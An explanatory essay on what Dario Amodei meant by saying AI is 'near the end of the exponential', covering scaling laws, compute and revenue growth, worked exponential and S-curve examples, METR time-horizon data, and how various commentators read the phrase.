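# What Dario Amodei meant by "near the end of the exponential"

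## What did Amodei say, and what is "the exponential"?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we are near the end of the exponential". He meant that AI was close to matching the best human experts, and he expected the models to keep improving after that. Out of context, the sentence can be misread as a forecast that AI progress will soon fade.

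"The exponential" is Amodei's name for a process he has watched since the mid-2010s. Each year, AI companies multiply the computing power and data they put into their models, and the models can do more. The term comes from mathematics, where it means growth by the same factor in each period, and it describes the inputs better than the results.

### The remark

Amodei was a physicist and worked in biology before he moved to AI. His first job in the field, at the Chinese company Baidu, was to build the best speech recognition system he could. He noticed that bigger networks, longer training and more data improved it in a regular way. He later worked at OpenAI, where he co-wrote the original 2020 paper on scaling laws, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. He left at the end of that year and then co-founded Anthropic with a group of OpenAI colleagues.

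Amodei made the remark in the first minutes of his second interview with Patel, who published it as *Dario Amodei*, with the line about the exponential as its subtitle. A SmarterX company blog post, *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"*, dates the episode to 13 February 2026. Patel had first interviewed him at length in 2023, in the episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*.

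Patel opened by asking for the biggest update of the past three years. Amodei answered that the technology had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he was not sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". He was surprised by how little the public recognized "how close we are to the end of the exponential". He used the word "exponential" four times in that answer without defining it. Patel then asked what the exponential looked like now, and Amodei's reply takes up much of the first part of the interview.

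### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at x0 and doubles every d years, then after t years it stands at

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of one year, the growth looks like this:

| Years | Multiple of the starting value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

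Each doubling adds slightly more than all the earlier doublings together. The tenth, for example, adds 512 times the starting value, while the first nine add a total of 511 times. From any point on the curve, the earlier part therefore looks flat compared with the present. The formula has no end point, but exponential growth in the real world stops when something outside the formula, such as money or materials, runs short.

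By the same formula, a quantity that triples every year doubles about every seven and a half months and grows tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3).

### What is growing

Compute, or computing power, comes closest to textbook exponential growth. Amodei told Patel that the industry's compute was growing about threefold a year. He measured it by the electricity that new data centers draw, and estimated that perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts would be built in 2026, 30 to 40 in 2027, around 100 in 2028 and around 300 in 2029. He was doing the sums in his head and got the later figures by extending the tripling, so they aren't separate evidence that it will last.

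Amodei also uses "exponential" to describe what the models can do. He said they had gone from a "smart high school student" to a smart college student and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, with code furthest ahead. He made the same comparison in an earlier interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, and tied it to scaling laws. At India's AI Impact Summit in 2026, he compared this progress to a "Moore's law for intelligence", The American Bazaar reported. Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, which can be counted, but there is no unit for the difference between a good undergraduate and a good doctoral student. Without one, it is hard to say whether the progress is exponential, or even whether the steps are evenly spaced.

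He treats the spread of AI through the economy as separate from both. In the interview he calls it another fast exponential, "downstream" of the models' capability, and illustrates it with Anthropic's revenue. When he says "the exponential" without further description, he means the technology. He had used the term that way less than three weeks earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers that Fortune (2026) dates to late January. He makes a forecast there on the condition "If the exponential continues", which he says is not certain, though a decade of results supports it.

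### How a model learns

More compute leads to more capable models by way of training, which now has two main stages.

The first is pre-training. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers feed it text and have it predict each next word. After every prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more probable. Amodei argued in 2023 that predicting words well takes far more than grammar. For example, a model needs some arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals". If Chuck removes an object in a story while Mary is not looking, the model needs some grasp of what Mary believes to continue the story.

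The breadth of the text mattered as much as the amount. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on roughly a billion words, mostly fiction as Amodei remembers it, and what it learned carried over poorly to other kinds of writing. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei recalls that when he gave a model of that period a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern. It was doing a crude linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do.

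In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answer. For vaguer goals, such as a helpful tone, developers rely on human judgments. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei wrote that this stage was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, and that companies were racing to increase spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. A year later, he told Patel that RL was developing as pre-training had. He said developers had started with narrow tasks from math competitions, moved on to code, and were now adding many other tasks, and he expected RL to generalize broadly, as pre-training had.

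### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's performance to the compute and data that went into it. The best-known ones concern the loss, a number that expresses how badly a model predicts the next word. In its simplest form the law is a power law,

L = a · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. If α were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent, whether the increase was from one unit to ten or from a million to ten million.

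Amodei told Patel in 2023 that such predictions sometimes hold to several significant figures, a precision he would not expect outside physics. He also said nobody has a satisfying explanation for it. His guess, which he called hand-waving, was that language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones, so each tenfold increase captures a little more of the tail.

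Particular skills are much harder to predict than the loss. He compared the loss to the average climate and a skill such as arithmetic to the weather on one day. Skills seem to appear suddenly partly because people check only whether a model's answers are correct. A model may appear unable to add and then, one version later, able to do it, even though the probability it assigns to the right answer had long been rising. That probability can go from one in a million to one in a thousand before the model produces a correct sum.

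The question in those years was whether the regularity would hold for much larger models. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. Many observers expected diminishing returns, and Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* records the general surprise when they did not appear. Amodei later explained the underlying idea at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that fairly simple algorithms improve at all kinds of cognitive tasks when they are given more computation and more data.

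There is less public evidence about scaling in reinforcement learning (RL). Patel pointed out that outsiders could once track the loss across many orders of magnitude of compute, but that no comparable law for RL was publicly known. Amodei replied that other companies had published math contest results in which scores rose steadily with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of RL tasks. He gave no figures, so listeners can check the math contest claim against the published results but have only his word for the broader claim.

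### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei traces his confidence to a document that he says he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It covered AI in general, including robotics and game-playing systems. Its thesis was that clever new techniques matter much less than researchers like to think, and that a handful of plain factors decide the outcome. As he listed them to Patel in 2026, they are:

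1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective function (the target toward which training pushes the model) that can go on scaling, such as next-word prediction or the reward in RL;
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable.

Amodei gave the list from memory, and it has changed between tellings. In 2023 he named the number of parameters, left out the length of training, and included "symmetries", meaning that a network's design should suit the structure of its data. He also said that he had forgotten the seventh item and that the document was still unpublished. Both versions have the same core, and in both the main role of ingenuity is to remove obstacles. On this view, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models,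 succeeded because it could use information from much earlier in a long text, which older designs lost.

The hypothesis links the two things that Amodei calls exponential. A company can spend money to multiply its compute, data and training time. If those are most of what matters, a company that keeps multiplying them can expect better models without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

Patel raised an objection to Amodei from Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who is skeptical of language models even though his essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes a similar case for general methods and computation. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn how to use Excel, so the industry may be scaling the wrong thing.

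Amodei acknowledged that it is puzzling that models need so much more text than people do. By his 2023 estimate, a person encounters hundreds of millions of words before age 18, while a model trains on hundreds of billions or trillions. He explained that a model starts from random numbers, whereas a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so training has to do some of the work of evolution as well as some of the learning a person does in a lifetime. The practice environments are meant to provide variety. Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill, just as nobody tried to show GPT-2 every possible sentence. This is a fair explanation of why inefficient learning need not stop progress while the inputs keep multiplying. But the analogy with GPT-2 can't establish whether practice on many tasks produces a general worker, which has to be tested.

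### Why the results rise in a straight line

The scores that Amodei describes are log-linear in compute: they rise by a fixed amount each time the compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. In the DeepSeek essay Amodei gives an invented example. A model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. As a formula, with C as the cost in millions of dollars,

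score = 20 + 20 · log10(C)

Now let spending on compute triple every year, the rate he gave Patel for the industry.

| Year | Training cost | Score | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 20.0% | |
| 1 | $3 million | 29.5% | 9.5 points |
| 2 | $9 million | 39.1% | 9.5 points |
| 3 | $27 million | 48.6% | 9.5 points |
| 4 | $81 million | 58.2% | 9.5 points |

Every 2.1 years the cost has grown tenfold and the score has gained another 20 points. The input follows an exponential curve and the score follows a straight line. The first 9.5 points cost an extra $2 million and the last 9.5 an extra $54 million. (The line cannot run on forever, of course, since no score passes 100 percent.)

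Better methods make the line steeper. Amodei calls an improvement that halves the compute needed for a given result a 2x "compute multiplier". His team estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.7 a year, and by January 2025 his guess was about 4. If that guess and the tripling of compute were independent, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year and the score in the example would rise by more than 21 points a year. This estimate is rough because it combines two rough numbers from different years. The line would still be straight, and would bend upward only if the yearly growth factor rose.

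Amodei relied on the same arithmetic when Patel suggested that an AI company expecting fast progress should put more than half of its compute into research and forgo the profit. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising the share to 70 percent would cost another $20 billion but multiply the training compute by only 1.4. That increase would add about three points on the scale of the coding example, and he thought the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers. He therefore accepts both diminishing returns to each extra dollar and steady progress over the years, which are compatible as long as the total keeps multiplying.

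"The exponential" is therefore a loose name for the rise in capability, as Amodei has partly admitted. In a 2023 conversation with Patel, he called it a "metaphorical exponential" and said he distrusted any precise mathematical forecast of how things would go. He also said that loss curves were already starting to bend, while measures of practical performance kept rising roughly linearly.

The metaphor still has some merit, because equal steps in a score need not be equally important. Amodei suggests that another tenfold increase in training may separate an undergraduate's skill from a PhD's, and that the last small improvements in prediction may distinguish a physics paper by Einstein from one by another physicist. If each step is worth several times as much as the one before, the models' value grows exponentially while their scores rise in a straight line. However, this is a claim about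 the value of intelligence, which scaling laws don't measure.

### A country of geniuses in a data center

Amodei had defined the level of ability he has in mind when he talks about being near the end before the interview, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the good that AI might do. He calls it "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI (artificial general intelligence). Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing, so it could prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels. It would have every tool a remote worker has, including text, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It could carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed, as a good employee would. It would have no body, but it could run robots and laboratory equipment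 through a computer.

The remaining two properties are that the computers that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies could work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei summarizes the full list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asks readers to picture 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world.

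A model could outscore every professor on exams and still fall short of the definition because it loses track of a week-long project or uses ordinary software clumsily. Some parts of the definition are also easier to verify than others. Engineers can count a model's copies and measure how fast they work, but no agreed test establishes that a model is smarter than a Nobel laureate at biology.

Amodei told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it. "We don't have that now," he said.

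## What is ending, if the growth continues?

An exponential function has no last point, so "the end of the exponential" needs interpreting before anyone can judge whether it is true. Four readings fit the words:

- (a) Growth levels off. The curve was really the lower part of an S, and the flat top is close.
- (b) The curve reaches a landmark, the level of the best human experts, and carries on past it.
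- (c) The steepest rise is about to come, and everything so far will soon look small.
- (d) The tests run out. Models score so near the top of every test pegged to human ability that the tests no longer measure progress, whatever the models do next.

Someone who accepts (a) should expect the next few generations of models to disappoint, while someone who accepts (b) or (c) should expect them to change the world more than all the earlier ones did. If only (d) is true, nobody could tell from test scores which of these two outcomes was happening.

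### A worked example

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. In one version nothing limits it. In the other it follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off, with a ceiling of 1,000:

x(t) = 1000 / (1 + 999 · 2^(−t))

On the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling the quantity has reached. Near the start, the quantity almost doubles each year. At half the ceiling, its growth rate has halved, and close to the ceiling it hardly grows.

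| Year | Unlimited doubling | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 89% |

In year 5 the two versions differ by 3 percent, which is too little for any existing measurement of AI ability to detect. The height of the ceiling is just as hard to detect, because raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 would only change the year 5 value from 31.0 to 31.9. Early data therefore can't separate (a) from (b), and the slowdown is easy to miss even later. The logistic curve looks steepest on an ordinary graph in year 10, when it makes its largest yearly gain of about 167 units, but by then it has already fallen to half the value of the unlimited one.

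Under reading (b), there is no ceiling, and 1,000 is only a level the curve passes. The curve passes it just before year 10 and reaches eight times that level by year 13. In year 9 an observer could truthfully say the curve was near 1,000, but nobody could infer from that what would happen afterwards.

The height of the mark makes little difference to the date. Halving it to 500 makes the crossing one year earlier, and doubling it to 2,000 makes it one year later. So someone can be vague about what counts as a genius and still be fairly definite about when the geniuses will arrive, as long as the quantity keeps doubling. This doesn't hold if growth has a ceiling. The logistic curve takes until year 13 to reach a mark at 891, which steady doubling reaches in a little under ten years, and it never reaches 1,100.

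Reading (c) comes from the same numbers. In year 7 the unlimited quantity stands at 128, and only three doublings remain before it passes 1,000. It will add 896 units in those three years, after adding 127 in the first seven. An observer who judged by the level would conclude that the process had barely begun, because 128 is only about 13 percent of 1,000.

For (d), suppose that a test converts a value of x into a score of x / (x + 999). The unlimited version would score 3 percent in year 5, 20 percent in year 8, 51 percent in year 10 and 89 percent in year 13. These scores trace exactly the same S-curve as the logistic curve, even though the quantity doubles every year. Between years 13 and 16, the quantity would grow another eightfold but its score would rise by less than ten points, so a flattening score is poor evidence that ability has flattened.

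### The same problem in real data

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, avoids bounded scores by measuring a "time horizon", which has no upper limit. The horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In its original study, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), dated four days before Patel released the interview, makes the best technical case for (a). Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit the slowdown had already begun. The S-curve also fitted better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The comparison favors the S-curve, as Ge and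 colleagues acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimize errors in the horizon itself, while METR had minimized errors in its logarithm, and they judged both curves on the data used to fit them.

They also suggest why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their model, an AI system's capability is the product of two technologies, the base model and later training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. As one flattens, the other is still rising, so the product keeps climbing. They prove that a chain of such curves keeps growing until the last one passes its inflection point, though the growth rate falls as each component flattens. They estimate the inflection point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. After that, only a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep the exponential going.

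Amodei described the same two layers to Patel, pre-training with reinforcement learning on top, but he disagrees with Ge and colleagues about pre-training. They think progress in base models has flattened because further scaling cost too much, while he said pre-training was "continuing to give us gains".

The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't rule out either, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Eight months later, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They criticized how METR estimates its horizons but did not challenge the exponential trend in a chart that by then ran to May 2026. This counts against the simple S-curve, which should have been flattening for almost a year. It doesn't test the two-part model,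 because the chart ends before the forecasts separate.

Levelling off is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about AI, but we need to look at Amodei's words to tell whether he was proposing it.

### "Continue as it has before"

The decisive passage comes in the last part of the interview, which begins 1 hour and 47 minutes in. In Patel's published transcript, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he asks why the United States and China should not both have a country of geniuses in a data center. He then remarks that in 2023 he kept asking about some decisive moment two or three years away. Now that those years have passed, he says, progress has simply continued and people use AI for more things.

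Amodei replied that "the exponential of the underlying technology will continue as it has before". The models would keep getting smarter, even after they amounted to a country of geniuses. Along the way, he expected "certain distinguished points on the exponential", which companies, individuals and countries would reach at different times. One might be the level at which nuclear deterrence stops being reliable, and another the level at which one side can see into every computer system that lacks an equivalent defense. He didn't know whether there would be a single critical moment, several, or a longer window.

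This is very hard to reconcile with (a). At the start of the interview, Amodei said that "the exponential of the underlying technology" had gone roughly as he expected. A few sentences later he said that "we are near the end of the exponential". Both statements are about the same exponential, so they contradict each other if "end" meant that growth would stop, but agree if it meant a point of arrival.

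Other parts of the interview support this reading. Just before Amodei first mentioned the end, he compared the models' progress to the climb from high school student to professional. That scale ends at the top of human expertise, though intelligence need not stop there. When Patel came back to "the end of the exponential" some ten minutes later, he treated it as something that would arrive by a certain date, and asked why Amodei thought it was one year away and not ten. Amodei answered with his odds for the country of geniuses and didn't object that Patel had misunderstood him.

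Later still, Amodei imagined that the country of geniuses had arrived and asked how long it would then take to cure all diseases. He called the arrival "the starting gun", which suggests that he didn't expect progress to stop there. His complaint about the public also makes sense only if he meant that something momentous was close. He found it "absolutely wild" that people were still arguing about the same old political issues, but they would have had little reason to stop if AI were about to stall.

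Amodei's other statements from 2026 are consistent with this. In his January essay, he dismissed the periodic talk of AI "hitting a wall" and described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in its cognitive abilities. Less than a week after the interview came out, he said in a speech in India that "we are now well advanced on that curve" (Business Today, 2026). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer", the country of geniuses is likely to follow.

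The June sentence shows how much (a) and (b) differ. The arrival depends on continued growth, so if growth levelled off first, the "end" that Amodei has in mind would be delayed or never come. In the same essay he refers to "the current stage of the exponential", which implies that other stages will follow. He also uses "exponential" more loosely there, writing that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in cognitive capabilities as computing power grows, whereas he had told Patel that results rise log-linearly.

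All of this is evidence about what Amodei believes, and he doesn't present those beliefs as certain. In his January essay, he says that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine" and that powerful AI could be much more than one or two years away.

### Is the steepest part still to come?

Amodei often talks as in (c). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Fortune reported, he predicted that people would be "surprised at how the exponential turns upward" after a long stretch in which it seems to go very slowly. *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (The News International, 2026) reports that he used the image again in a September interview with CBS News, counting the doublings from one to 32 and describing the curve as now visibly bending upward.

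The Patel interview has less of this. Patel asked why the company with the best coding model did not pull away from the others, if such models make their own developers so much more productive. Amodei described an advantage that builds slowly, like a snowball. He said his theme throughout was "soft takeoff, soft, smooth exponentials", although fairly steep ones. He placed himself between two extremes. One is that AI takes forever to spread through the economy, or makes no progress at all. The other, which he admitted to caricaturing, is that recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) leads almost at once to machines enclosing the sun.

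Part of the upward bend comes from how people draw the graph. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, an exponential is a straight line. Where the bend appears also depends on the chosen mark. By year 7, the quantity in the worked example has already passed 100, but it has covered only 13 percent of the distance to 1,000 and about 0.01 percent of the distance to a million.

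The steepest part of an exponential always lies ahead. That was as true in 2016 as in 2026, so (c) can't explain why Amodei thought the end was *near* without the landmark from (b). With that landmark, (c) explains how a process can be close to its goal in time while most of the distance still lies ahead. A person who judges AI by what it has changed so far is considering only the 13 percent of the distance already covered.

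In a stronger version of (c), the growth rate itself rises, so the curve would bend upward even on a logarithmic axis. Amodei expects coding models to speed up the work of AI companies, and he told Patel that the effect had only recently become noticeable. But he presented it as a gradual addition to the curve, and nothing in the interview suggests that he meant this acceleration by "the end."

### Tests that run out

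In its post about the interview, SmarterX says "end" means an "endgame", not a slowdown. In this phase, AI systems saturate every benchmark pegged to human ability. The idea of an endgame fits what Amodei said, but the benchmarks are SmarterX's addition, since he never defines the end by test scores.

Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, which tests how well models operate a computer, had climbed from perhaps 15 percent to 65–70 percent in about a year and a quarter. He added that benchmarks are always imperfect and that there may be harder ones. He cared more about whether models would become reliable enough to be given a real job, such as editing Patel's videos.

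Saturation is better understood as a side effect of approaching human level. It can also happen much too early to show that models have reached that level, because a test, unlike a job, has a fixed list of questions. Even a scale with no maximum score can run short of human comparisons. METR's scale depends on how long people take to do each task, but Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29 percent of its 228 tasks, METR had no usable timings from human attempts and relied on an expert's estimate. A measure based on human performance is bound to become harder to maintain as models approach the limits of that performance, whether or not their progress slows.

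### What Amodei does expect to bend

The slowdown reading has some basis. In the same interview, Amodei forecasts, or at least guesses, that growth will slow in his company's revenue, the industry's compute, and the value of additional intelligence.

**Revenue.** Anthropic's sales had grown about tenfold a year, by the round numbers that Amodei gave Patel.

| Year | Revenue at the start | Revenue at the end |
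|---|---|---|
| 2023 | zero | $100 million |
| 2024 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $9–10 billion |

He called this growth "bizarre" and said that the company had added another few billion in January 2026 alone. He also said the growth obviously could not go on forever, because "the GDP is only so large", and guessed that it would slow somewhat that year. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion at the start of 2026, it would reach $100 billion at the end of that year, $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. During 2029 it would pass the roughly $50 trillion that Patel gave as the world's total wages.

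Amodei keeps this dated forecast of slower revenue growth separate from his remark about the end. A listener could easily confuse the two, since he calls revenue growth exponential too. He treats revenue as part of the spread of AI through the economy, a separate exponential in which legal reviews, security checks and purchasing departments all take time. The day after the episode appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that he was confident about the technical milestone and less certain when the economic returns would come. Revenue growth could therefore slow while the models improved as fast as ever.

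His guess about the bend was modest. He thought a country of geniuses might be a compelling enough product to keep revenue growing three- to tenfold a year even at hundreds of billions of dollars, though he called that extremely hard and unprecedented. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a documentary released that June, he told the interviewer Emily Chang that the company's growth had been a "smooth exponential" and had recently given it the highest revenue of any AI company. That doesn't show whether his guess was right, since growth at a somewhat lower steady rate would still be a smooth exponential.

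The limit on compute is more serious for (a), because compute is one of the main inputs to the technology. Compute triples every year, while Amodei thinks the economy may grow by 10 to 20 percent a year even with powerful AI. At those rates, compute's share of the economy multiplies by at least 2.5 every year. "At some point you run out of money in the economy," he said. If compute ever became most of what the economy produces, the size of the economy would cap it.

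Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at $10–15 billion a year, so the 300 gigawatts he projected for 2029 would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. If capacity kept tripling every year at the same cost per gigawatt, the bill would be $27–40 trillion in 2031 and $81–122 trillion in 2032, which is well above Patel's estimate of all wages. So on these numbers the tripling has to end by the early 2030s, and investors might well stop funding it before then.

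When Amodei explained how AI companies will eventually make money, he described an equilibrium in which the country of geniuses exists and the growth in training budgets is "more leveled out". Companies would by then spend about the same on each new model as on the last. This is the strongest support for (a) in the interview. It places the end of exponential spending after the country of geniuses arrives, and possibly quite soon after.

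Amodei says in the same answer that algorithmic improvements would continue, so models would keep getting better even on a flat budget. In the coding example from his DeepSeek essay, more compute and better methods together raised the score by more than 21 points a year. With compute held flat, better methods would still raise it by 12 points a year.

That is a marked slowdown, and the real one would probably be larger, since researchers also need compute to find better methods. It also seems to conflict with the prediction that the exponential will "continue as it has before". Amodei doesn't reconcile the two statements. The most natural explanation is that they refer to different times. In the China discussion he was talking about what happens when the models reach and pass human level, and he expected the cap on compute "in the end". So on his account, (a) may well describe a later part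 of the curve, but it doesn't describe the part he said was near.

The third limit is on the value of more intelligence. In the decisive passage, right after saying that the models can keep getting smarter, Amodei raised the question of diminishing returns on their value in the world. He asked how much it would matter if AI kept improving after it had "already solved human biology". The models could then work on more and more obscure mathematics, but the results might not matter to anyone.

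He sees the same thing on a small scale in existing products. He said that making a chatbot smarter already does little for the average consumer, and he attributed this to the limits of the chatbot rather than the models. The distinction is sound, because a product can limit how much people benefit from a better model. In both cases he is talking about what people can do with added ability, and he assumes that models keep improving. Diminishing returns to intelligence would require models to keep improving past the point where it is useful, rather than stop improving.

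Amodei never uses "near the end of the exponential" to mean a slowdown, and he expects the main slowdown to come after the country of geniuses arrives. His premises do allow a fairly strong version of the slowdown reading, though. Together, the three limits might make revenue, compute and usefulness all grow much more slowly within several years of that landmark, and a historian could reasonably call that the end of the exponential era.

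His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had also lent some support to the slowdown reading in January 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reported on an interview in which she quoted that line from her colleagues. She said that every year people at the company had thought the pace couldn't possibly last, but it had. She added that there was no guarantee it would continue, and that Anthropic might be wrong.

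She gave no date and predicted only the obvious, that the growth must stop sometime. Still, anyone who remembered her remark in February could easily have thought her brother was announcing that the growth was stopping. Her remark also shows that people inside Anthropic treated a slowdown as possible, so his confidence looks more like a judgment about the odds than something the company knew.

On his website, Glenn Lockwood raises a different difficulty in his comments on the January essay. He reads Amodei's "smooth, unyielding increase" as a reinterpretation of the scaling laws, in which progress is jagged in detail but smooth overall, and compares it to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it still holds. The warning is fair, because if pre-training slows and reinforcement learning takes over, and then something else takes over from that, a believer can always say that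 the exponential has continued. Ge and colleagues would describe the same history as a series of S-curves, each of which needed a successor. The claim that the exponential will continue is testable only if someone fixes the quantity to be measured in advance, which Amodei did not do in the interview.

### Was it a poor choice of words?

The text supports (b). Amodei meant that AI was close to the level of the best human experts, which is one point on a curve he expected to continue. His liking for (c) explains some of the urgency in his tone, and (d) is likely to happen to tests along the way. (a) is not what he meant, because he rejects it in nearly the same words he had used to introduce the exponential.

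The phrase was still a poor one, because "the end of the exponential" most naturally means the point where growth stops being exponential. Amodei's sentence didn't mention human experts, and he didn't define "the exponential" when he used it. He clarified what he meant more than an hour and three quarters later, in an argument about China. Patel then made the ambiguous phrase the title of the episode, where far more people would see it than would reach the explanation.

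Amodei was speaking off the cuff, and "end" can also mean a destination, as in the end of a road. He had just described the ladder from high school student to professional, so a close listener could tell what destination he meant. But "well advanced on that curve", which he used in India within days, is better because it expresses almost the same thought without suggesting that the curve is about to stop. He could have been more exact by using his own term from the China discussion and saying that AI was approaching a distinguished point on the exponential.

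## Who read the phrase as a slowdown, and why?

Some people took Amodei to mean that AI progress was about to slow. Others explained, on the day the interview came out, that he had meant something else. A handful of blogs, summaries and comments can't show how common each reading was, but they show fairly well how people arrived at it.

### Readers who heard a slowdown

Dev Patnaik, who runs a strategy consultancy, gives the fullest explanation of the phrase as meaning a slowdown, in Jump Associates' *Dario Amodei and The Challenge of Future Focused Leadership*. He says the past decade of progress came from brute force, and Amodei is starting to see signs that it can't continue. In Patnaik's account, compute becomes scarce and expensive, the supply of data grows more slowly, and each further gain takes disproportionately more effort. "That's when the curve begins to bend," he writes. He says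 Amodei is surprised by "the lack of preparation for that slowdown".

Patnaik's evidence is Amodei's remark about how few people recognize "how close we are to the End of the Exponential". Patnaik adds the capital letters, which make the phrase look like the name of an era. He also adds the slowdown and the lack of preparation, which the remark doesn't mention. He takes the limits on money and compute from Amodei, but applies them to the present, whereas Amodei was describing the period after the country of geniuses arrives.

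The mistake matters because Patnaik builds management advice on it. According to his firm's research, about 16 percent of people focus on the future, 14 percent on the past and 70 percent on the present. He argues that the present-minded majority expects model improvements and strong investment to continue, and can't take in a warning that progress is slowing. Amodei thinks the public makes nearly the opposite mistake, looking at the modest effects AI has had so far and failing to extrapolate. A company that followed Patnaik's reading would prepare for disappointing growth rather than for the software Amodei expects, which would match its best experts.

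The phrase also reads as a slowdown if the word "growth" is added. In *Dario Amodei on AI Scaling, Economic Diffusion, and the End of Exponential Growth*, a summary on the website Feedbagel, danielmorozoff describes the interview as suggesting that "we're approaching the end of exponential growth in AI capabilities". The first of the summary's five "key quotes" is that Amodei thinks a country of geniuses is just a few years away. The two claims could both be true if growth slowed just as AI reached that level, but the summary doesn't explain how they fit together.

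Emily Laird, who hosts a podcast on generative AI, read the phrase as expressing both a slowdown and urgency. The description of her episode correctly presents Amodei's line as a complaint that people are not paying attention. It also ties the line to the rising cost of "more data, more compute, bigger models", and suggests that the next gains may come from research breakthroughs, better reliability and extra computation while a model is answering. This differs from Amodei's view that raw compute and data matter most and that scaling them still improves models.

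### Readers who heard an arrival

gu-log's *Anthropic's CEO Declares* (2026), a blog post from the day of the interview, includes a running commentary by an AI persona called Clawd. Clawd remarks that the phrase "sounds like bad news" and then corrects the impression: "Dario isn't saying growth is stopping." On the same date, Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential* (2026) explained that the exponential was ending "not because progress is slowing" but because models were about to reach the level of human experts. SmarterX also ruled out a slowdown before offering its own explanation, the endgame. Three writers would hardly have bothered to deny the same thing if the phrase had been clear.

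Their explanations were closer to Amodei's meaning, but most of them still implied a ceiling. Clawd compares AI to a student whose exam scores have climbed from 30 to 60 to 80 and will soon reach 95, and says the curve is about to hit the ceiling of human intelligence. The post itself places Amodei near the top of a mountain. Exam scores stop at 100, a climber can't go higher than the summit, and an endgame is the last part of a game. Stellar Moments calls the approaching moment an "inflection point", which on an S-curve is where growth stops getting steeper. A reader who remembered the image but forgot the denial could easily conclude that AI would stop improving at human level, whereas Amodei expects it to keep improving.

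SmarterX made the opposite mistake in its closing comments and overstated the acceleration. "Capability is accelerating on a curve," it wrote, while adoption was "crawling in a straight line". Amodei had described both as exponential, and he expected capability to accelerate only gradually.

A reader of The VC Corner, a newsletter, commented that the phrase "sounds like things slowing down", but that the newsletter's breakdown of the interview felt more like "standing at the base of a vertical wall". The wall here is the curve itself, seen from just before its steepest part, rather than an obstacle that stops progress, as it is in most arguments about AI.

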